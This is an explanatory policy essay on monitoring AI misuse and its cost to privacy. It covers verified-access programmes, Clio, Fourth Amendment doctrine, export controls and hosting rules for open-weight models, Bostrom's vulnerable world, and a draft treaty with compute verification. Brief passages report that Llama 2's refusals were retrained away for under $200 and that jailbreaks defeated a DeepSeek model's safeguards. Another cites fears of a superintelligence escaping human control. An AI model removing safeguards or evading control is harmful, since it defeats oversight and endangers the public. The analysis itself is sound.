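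In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Many states adopted some version of the rule. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that it had any comparable duty to warn and argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

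The therapists' experience also suggests that mandatory reporting could backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. This is only one statistical study, and a chatbot is not a therapist. But if a reporting duty made troubled people hide their intentions, the police would receive fewer useful warnings, and those people would lose a chance to be talked out of violence.

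### Proving who you are to use a stronger model

Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, and the hackers who posed as security testers in 2025 exploited this overlap. A model that refuses all of those questions can't help defenders repair software. Verified access is meant to solve this problem by giving stronger capabilities to users who prove their identity and purpose.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and researchers who need the most permissive models go through further vetting. Members still may not create malware, steal data or test systems without permission. In April OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security requests. The company also warned that it might restrict such models for customers whose data it could not see, so a researcher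 might have to accept monitoring as well as an identity check.

Anthropic began more restrictively, offering its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some forty other organisations that maintain important software. A separate Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply to use another Claude model for work that its safeguards would otherwise block, such as looking for flaws or testing a client's defences.

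In 2025, OpenAI offered a less restricted GPT-5 to vetted customers working in biodefence and the life sciences. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from the classifiers that block dangerous biological questions. These arrangements suit a laboratory with a compliance office better than a retired virologist or a student.

People outside the programmes complain mostly about false suspicion. When OpenAI's systems flagged a user of GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, for suspected risky security work, they could switch that user to an older model. Programmers doing ordinary work reported on public forums that this had happened to them, and they had to verify their identity to fix it. Independent security researchers often have no employer to vouch for them, and some publish under pseudonyms because companies have threatened to sue people who expose flaws. These individual complaints don't show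 how often qualified people fail to get into the programmes. Outsiders would need the numbers of applications and refusals, with reasons, to work that out.

Verified access is easier to defend than identity checks on every user because it collects a lot of information about only a fairly small group, whose members can decide whether the capability is worth the loss of privacy. But it does not replace the scanning of everyone else's conversations, and a foreign intelligence service can get around it by setting up a convincing security company or stealing a real researcher's account.

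### Studying conversations without reading them

Companies also want to know how people use their models in general, which does not require anyone to read a particular person's messages. In 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude does the reading:

1. Claude extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out personal details.
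2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that involve too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can explore without seeing the original text, and checks the descriptions for private information.

In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy. It also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had sometimes flagged job seekers' CVs and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts, whose conversations looked like a violation only when viewed together. Staff investigating misuse can therefore trace some groups of conversations back to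 accounts, so the privacy protection depends partly on who has permission to do this.

Researchers at Google proposed a system called Urania in 2025 with a mathematical guarantee, known as differential privacy. It adds random noise so that including or excluding any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a small factor:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

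Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, one person's conversation can raise the probability of any published result by at most about 11%. A second small term often allows for rare failures.

The same guarantee makes such a system useless against a lone attacker. Because one conversation can hardly affect the results, they cannot reveal that one user is planning a shooting. Clio has a similar limit because it drops small groups. Both methods can show that questions about a pathogen are becoming more common, or that a classifier wrongly flags nurses, but a company has to examine individual conversations to find one dangerous person.

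### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a company that searches its own computers for its own reasons and finds a threat can generally give the police what it found. This private-search rule does not apply when the company acts for the government.

The Supreme Court took a broad view of what counts as a government search in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Court held that even the optional tests were government searches, because officials had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that they wanted the results. It upheld the tests as reasonable, given the danger that impaired crew members posed.

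The law on child abuse images shows how a reporting duty can avoid this problem. American companies must report any such material they discover, but the law does not require them to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the companies' searches were private because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in De Mello Barreto).

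A law that made AI companies report credible threats their staff had already found would probably survive on the same reasoning. But if the law made them scan every conversation, the scanning would become a government search of everyone who uses the service. Courts might still uphold it if they found it reasonable. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected police roadblocks that checked drivers for drugs without any suspicion, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. It added that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. Scanning only for attempts to build biological weapons would therefore be easier to defend than scanning for all crime. If a court found the searches unconstitutional, prosecutors could lose the evidence against a real attacker.

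Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened his files. The Ninth Circuit held that an investigator needed a warrant to open them, because this went further than Google's search. By analogy, if an AI company sent the police conversations that only a classifier had examined, officers might need a warrant to read them. A rule that encouraged automatic reporting to save staff time could therefore make the reports less useful.

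These cases do not settle how to treat the wide range of government pressure between a polite request and a legal order. Officials can threaten regulation or offer contracts, and after *Skinner* a court might treat enough encouragement as direction. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits add financial pressure on companies to monitor more, though a company that searches to avoid paying damages still has its own reason for searching.

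De Mello Barreto suggests limits for any mandatory system. Software would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, companies would not send the government unflagged conversations, and police could not use the data for lesser crimes. Independent boards would review the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access. These limits would address function creep, but they would also have excluded the cases of the Florida stalker and the Tumbler Ridge attacker, which produced most of the public demand for reporting.

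De Mello Barreto also warns that requiring companies to report only what they find may encourage them to look less. They could encrypt conversations so that their own staff cannot read them, or supply models that run entirely on the user's device. Users who want to avoid monitoring can already download an open-weight model and run it privately.

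## Controlling models that anyone can download

Identity checks and conversation monitoring work only when users reach a model through a company. If the model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, that company can cut off access at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

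The developer of an open-weight model could not have obeyed that order. People who have downloaded the weights can run the model without an account, the developer gets no log of what they ask, and nobody can recall the copies. A location check might find the server, but it would not show which model was running on it.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable drive and can run in the memory of one server with eight H100 chips. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming card. To monitor how models are used, a government would therefore have to consider anyone with a fast computer, not just the few companies that train frontier models.

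### The best open models are Chinese

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that independent measures place K3 within one generation of the leading American models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Such estimates rely on test scores, which can overstate the ability of models tuned for the tests, but the gap is probably months, not years.

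A joint investigation published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used Chinese open models widely. It found no American open model that could compete on price and performance. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore stop American developers, but anyone who wanted an open model could still download a Chinese one such as Kimi K3.

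The committee attributed much of China's apparent progress to "extraction", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If that is right, American companies could slow Chinese open models by protecting their own closed models from extraction. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added new defences against it in October. But these defences involve examining more closely what paying customers ask, so controlling open models this way would also reduce the privacy of people who use closed ones.

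Sharma reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on the weights of its own companies' most advanced models. Such controls would stop new releases but would not affect the copies people already have.

### Requiring permission to publish

American export rules do not cover software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on a public website is enough, according to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. So a rule that stopped a company from sending model weights to one foreign customer would not stop it from posting them online for anyone to download.

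The exclusion has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine tool or 3D printer make a gun. The Commerce Department added the gun exception by regulation in 2020, so it could try to add another for model weights without waiting for Congress. The gun files are the closer comparison to model weights, because officials worried about what a machine would do with the files rather than what a reader would learn from them.

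The US Department of Commerce has so far chosen not to restrict open models. In July 2024 one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised the government to monitor them for evidence of serious risk instead. Officials can do this by testing published models, without collecting information about the people who use them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) followed that advice. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted open models. The bureau knew of no open model above that threshold, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Its examples of the benefits were small research groups studying safety and small companies building translation tools.

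The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. Each release of a strong open model, from any country, would therefore have reduced the number of models under control. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

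A licence to publish would involve watching very few people, mostly staff at the largest developers, and it is the only control that applies before copies exist. Two proposals from 2026 could have a similar effect. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026). In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their most advanced models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A company loses that ability once it publishes a model's weights, so unless the bill exempted open models, it might in practice forbid these companies to publish their most advanced ones. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

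The administration's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Tech Policy Press published an argument for a middle course: banning open models would be a terrible idea, but their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks as other developers do. Testing before release makes more sense for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can correct an open model after its release.

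### Policing the sites that host models

Most people get open models from a few websites, above all Hugging Face, an American company. A government could order these sites to remove a model without collecting much information about their users.

One website has already tried to restrict models used for sexual deepfakes. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model files for imitating particular people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, mostly from the site Civitai. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Within weeks users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported. Removal helps somewhat against casual users, such as spiteful teenagers, because it makes models harder to find. It does little against a determined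 group, which can use file-sharing networks that have no central server to close. The French company Mistral has released models that way.

In summer 2026 the Trump administration reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It also considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter against broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*), and Sharma counts more than 230 other signatories. According to Zhou, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over the allegations of large-scale extraction by mid-October.

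Making companies liable for hosting models could also backfire. Some American cloud companies run Chinese models for customers, and they have account and payment records and can notice an attack. If they stopped hosting these models, a customer could run one privately, where nobody would notice an attack, or use the Chinese developer's service, which would send the customer's data to China.

### Identifying the people who download

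A developer could instead check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Meta tried this in February 2023, when it offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. An identity check fails as soon as one approved person shares the file, but the record of who complied with it remains.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, made the most severe American proposal in January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones at low cost. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban importing AI technology developed in China, including anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. A court could well treat downloading a Chinese model as importing it, although the bill does not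 mention downloading. On that reading, anyone who wilfully downloaded one would face criminal penalties under export law of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Another part of Hawley's bill would forbid Americans to conduct AI research with Chinese universities, laboratories or companies, or to send research information directly to China or receive it from there. A person could be fined up to $1 million and an organisation up to $100 million, and both would lose federal grants and contracts. The bill would be harsher on scientists than the China Initiative because it would make the collaboration itself an offence, whereas prosecutors under the China Initiative had to show that the scientist had lied.

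*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from the Office of Senator Hawley, called DeepSeek's model "data-harvesting" and argued that Americans should stop subsidising Chinese innovation. The data-harvesting complaint is reasonable about DeepSeek's app, which sends conversations to China, but it does not apply to downloaded weights running on a computer with no connection to DeepSeek. The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

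To enforce such a ban, investigators would need download logs from websites or traffic records from internet providers, and then some way to tell who had used the computer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a much milder burden, a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee sent back a card asking for it. The Court reasoned that people would be afraid to put their names to such a request. If model weights count as speech, a register of people who download Chinese models would have the same problem.

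Sharma doubts that a download ban would be lawful and notes that Congress has restricted Chinese models only in the government's own purchases and use. For example, the December 2025 defence bill required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in an interview that Slashdot excerpted, that the government could restrict its own contractors but that banning the models was "ultimately impossible".

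Officials have since turned to milder ideas. In November 2026, the administration was considering making companies say on their websites if they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb would have to do so because its customer service agent uses a model from Alibaba. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. The House committee's report has a set of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running". Rules like these would collect information about companies' software, not about individuals, and customers might want that information. But the administration's aim is to discourage a lawful choice, and a small company might drop a model that suits it to avoid having to disclose it.

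Other proposals would help American developers compete with Chinese models instead of restricting those models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers who publish their weights. Neither proposal requires surveillance, but both would lead to more releases of powerful models, which cannot be recalled.

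### Inspecting private computers

The only place left to look is the machine that runs the model. Police can already search a computer with a warrant, but they need probable cause against its owner, and a person who uses an open model in private leaves little evidence to establish it.

Searching without suspicion would mean installing software on everyone's computer to look for forbidden files. Apple announced a similar plan in 2021, under which iPhones would compare photographs with known images of child abuse before uploading them. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Model files would also be harder to recognise than photographs. Changing one parameter changes a file's digital fingerprint, and retraining or compressing a model changes nearly all of its numbers while leaving it just as useful. A scanner would therefore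 have to monitor the computer's activity, which would expose the owner's other work. Instead, a government could limit who may own powerful chips, a measure included in proposals for a worldwide ban.

### The danger and how to measure it

Supporters of restriction argue mainly that publication is permanent. A company can fix a dangerous flaw in a closed model the same day it finds it, but it can't fix the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 model to stop refusing harmful requests, using a single chip and less than $200.

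A widely quoted comparison is weaker evidence. When testers used tricks to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American models answered 8%, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). This shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor, but the testers did not need the weights to defeat them, so a closed model with the same safeguards would have done as badly.

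Developers may be able to make it harder for others to teach a model dangerous knowledge by removing that knowledge from its original training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained without material about biological threats resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand. However, the model could still use dangerous information included in a question, and the method requires the cooperation of the developer, who may be in another country, such as China.

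Opponents of restriction argue that open models help research, because outsiders can examine a model's parameters, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. A company doesn't have to allow any of this with a closed model. Open models also protect privacy. A court made OpenAI hand over 20 million chats in a copyright case, but it could not have demanded chats that no company had stored. A lawyer with a client's files, or a woman planning to leave a violent husband, may have good reason to want a model that doesn't send their chats to anyone.

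The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Congress in December that open models lower costs across many industries, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Some signatories of the July letter also gain directly. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people can run models themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defends this as ordinary competition. It argues that customers who prefer a free model have decided that the best one is not worth the extra money. It says the more plausible case against Chinese open models is about trade. That matters for civil liberties because protecting American companies' revenue is a much poorer reason to monitor people than preventing a pandemic.

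In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to settle such arguments. They wanted critics to measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their method has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
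4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They applied this to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped the comparison. For example, a study might show that a model could explain how to obtain a pathogen, but not check whether the same information was available in a library.

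Later evidence on added risk varies by harm. For sexual deepfakes the added risk is plain, and the 15 million downloads from Civitai and similar sites are a fair measure of demand. In biology, OpenAI ran a careful test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, retraining the larger one to be as dangerous as possible. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered, and only slightly better in biology than other open models. This supports the decision to publish, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

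Kapoor and colleagues considered the added risk of hacking from open models low, but models have become much better at hacking since. In 2025 academics at New York University built prototype ransomware that used gpt-oss to write its attack code, and no AI company could see the requests. The state-backed hackers whom Anthropic caught that September had chosen Claude, a closed model that Anthropic monitored, which suggests that the open models then available were not good enough for them. Kimi K3 is so close to the frontier that the next group may choose an open model.

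Another flaw in the marginal-risk test is that it compares each new model with those already available, so a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release appearing to add much risk. To avoid this, a government would have to set a maximum level of danger in advance and refuse any release above it, whatever was already on the internet. It would then be blocking American models no more dangerous than Chinese ones that its citizens could still download.

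### Whether weights are speech

The 1990s encryption cases *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned source code that people could read. Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights, which are long lists of numbers.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the First Amendment generally does not protect sharing a model's weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but even an expert cannot read billions of parameters and learn what they mean. People share weights mainly so that a computer can carry out a task, so on this view a rule on weights is like a rule on a machine part. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, as they do to play video games, but answers that most users reach the models through a company's website and don't need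 the weights. That answer does not help a lawyer who cannot send confidential files to an outside company.

Paradis (2024), by contrast, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that language models are protected speech. A language model encodes a huge body of human speech, and its developers choose what to include. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Like a model, a digital photograph is a list of numbers that nobody can read without software, and the law protects it. If courts agreed, a limit on publishing language models would have to survive strict scrutiny, which means the government would have to prove a compelling need and show that it had restricted no more than necessary.

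Paradis makes this argument only for language models. He assumes that a protein-folding model would get the same protection as scientific data. The specialised biology models that worry officials most may therefore be easier to regulate than chatbots, whichever view prevails.

Even if courts found that weights are speech, they could still allow limits on distributing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the code did. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* proposes treating weights as tools for expression, which would get some protection but less than speech itself.

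*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, whatever the courts eventually decide. Firm deadlines and quick access to a judge, which the old encryption rules lacked, would be obvious candidates. A licensing office would find deadlines harder to accept for weights than for most exports, because it could never reverse a mistaken approval. A delay of a few months could be nearly as bad for the developer as a refusal, since a better Chinese model might be free to download by then.

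## A worldwide ban and the monitoring it would need

Nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights, so some researchers want governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from training the most dangerous models. Such a ban would need more monitoring than any AI measure now in force. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published the best-known argument for monitoring on that scale. It covers technology of every kind, and many of his examples involve weapons or biology.

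### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom considers this lucky.

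His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something as bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

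1. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

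The threat of punishment is not enough to stop those few people. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people, and a black ball might let each of them destroy a city. Police would have to catch them while they were still preparing.

Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. He does not predict that price, and his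 estimate covers the cost of running the system but not the harm to people of being constantly monitored.

Bostrom writes that after a few cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the chance of its being true is one reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, in proportion to how likely it is. He stops short of proposing such a system and declines to judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against, which include the help the system would give to despots. The first practical steps he suggests are modest, such as identity checks on buyers of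 biotechnology supplies and background checks on some laboratory staff.

Bostrom argues that states might need to build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond and such a system takes years to build. He accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system can operate. Such checks can fail without bad intent, as the secret court's supervision of the NSA's phone records programme did.

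In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) sets out a rival view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such a technology is extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. But he also takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive basic science should go on forever, and he wants whatever replaces it to keep most of the benefits of liberal values and institutions. He observes that the danger of a discovery depends on more than physics. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for instance, depends partly on people's immune systems. A society can therefore make itself less vulnerable by improving its defences, which requires much less monitoring.

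### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a worldwide AI ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades. They want to delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

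They worry less about misuse than about a superintelligence with the wrong goals, which they fear would escape human control and kill everyone, whoever had built it. Their draft therefore restricts an activity, and its monitoring mostly targets machines rather than suspicious people. This is better for equal treatment, because whether a training run breaks the rules doesn't depend on the engineer's nationality. But a careful developer would get no more freedom than a reckless one.

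The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, initially with no other members, and a technical body would run the system. The rules for a training run would depend on how many operations it used:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports it in advance and shows officials all the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
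| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions, for example for medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using the models they already had, but the ban would start at less computation than it took to train several models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took about 5 × 10^24.

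A second limit applies to hardware. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house them in a facility registered with the coalition. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and list them, with serial numbers where available, and would update the list every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but might have to move them into a larger data centre. Moving any AI chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count until officials had certified their destruction.

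Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president, favour a lower limit. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They admit that this would hamper a few people's interesting projects. But they argue that governments should not try to find the exact point at which a data centre becomes dangerous, because setting the limit too low would do little harm compared with setting it too high, which would lead to everyone's death.

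Both proposals rely on the fact that very few individuals own such hardware, which makes the ownership limits much less intrusive than they sound. This does not help people who rent the hardware. On the assumptions used above for cloud providers, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $17,000, which a university group or a small business could afford. To go above 10^22 operations, they would have to show officials all their training data and wait for two governments to agree. Scher and colleagues recognise that the data could include health records and trade secrets. Their draft requires supervision of the officials and a log of what they open, and it forbids inspectors to take data away.

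To find hidden chips, the coalition would rely heavily on its members' intelligence agencies. Governments would promise not to hide anything from one another's satellites and other remote sensing, and the technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A government could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. If the Executive Council agreed, inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Because the council would decide by consensus, China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory, so each would probably spy on the other as well.

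The draft does not mention warrants, but the 1998 American law it cites as a precedent, which implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, required officials to get one when a site's owner refused to let inspectors in. The same rule could work here, though a judge would need to see evidence, and a foreign intelligence agency might refuse to share it.

The whistleblower clauses would expand people's rights. They would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their relatives and close associates, from dismissal, prosecution and threats. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such a report, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers, such as an engineer at a secret Chinese data centre. The authors considered cash rewards but left them out of the text, noting that some might see them as paying citizens to betray their countries.

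### Checking a training limit without reading everything

Governments could check how much computing a developer used without examining everything it did. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way in 2023:

1. Each AI chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, but any change to them would produce a different one.
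2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at several stages.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer which training run produced them.
4. They repeat short parts of that run on a computer both sides trust. If the results match the record, they can accept the developer's account of how large the run was.
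5. Officials track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a stock that inspectors don't know about.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and a secret run uses 1,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors examine 300 chips, or 0.3%, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one with a fingerprint the owner cannot explain. The scheme does not cover home computers and is designed to keep a developer's model and data confidential.

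Scher and colleagues' draft is more intrusive because it limits methods as well as the amount of computation. Developers of medium-sized models could use only techniques on an approved list, and someone would have to read their code to check this, because counting operations does not show which techniques they used.

The draft allows a cruder check on data centres that only run existing models. Training needs chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables between its chips could answer users' questions but not train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras and measure power use and heat. Built-in chip features might eventually replace people on site, but the draft relies on an earlier estimate that reliable versions would take two to five years to develop.

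In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent verification methods. Some rely on features inside the chips, some on separate devices attached to them, and some on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They thought that together these methods could eventually let countries verify one another's compliance, but many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. They also wanted safeguards against abuse of the system.

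Governments care about what a model can do, and even a perfect count of operations would measure that only indirectly. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing by scientific advisers, notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that develop them.

All of these methods assume that running today's models is safe. Scher and colleagues accept that if an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it. That would be more invasive, because inspectors would need to know what people were asking the model. Scher and colleagues did not think models had clearly reached that point in August 2025. Models have improved greatly since, so a government that adopted the plan now might have to start with the more invasive version.

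### Why the limit would keep falling

A fixed limit on operations would allow increasingly capable models, for the same reason that a fixed threshold for cloud customers would miss them. Scher and colleagues rely on the same 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months. As a formula:

operations needed after t months = operations needed now × 2^(−t ÷ 8)

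Take a model that needs 10^24 operations today, exactly the proposed limit. The authors calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed with low-precision numbers, would need two years to train it. That is slow enough that the draft leaves such small groups of chips unmonitored. But fewer chips would do the same job in the same two years as algorithms improved:

| Months from now | Operations needed | H100s needed to finish in two years |
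|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 8 | 5 × 10^23 | 8 |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4 |
| 24 | 1.25 × 10^23 | 2 |
| 32 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 1 |

A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed would reach the same point about 19 months later, a little over four years from now, if the model fitted in its memory. The trend might slow down, but it can also speed up suddenly. According to the 2024 study, one invention, the "transformer" design used in modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would immediately reduce the safe number of chips from 16 to two.

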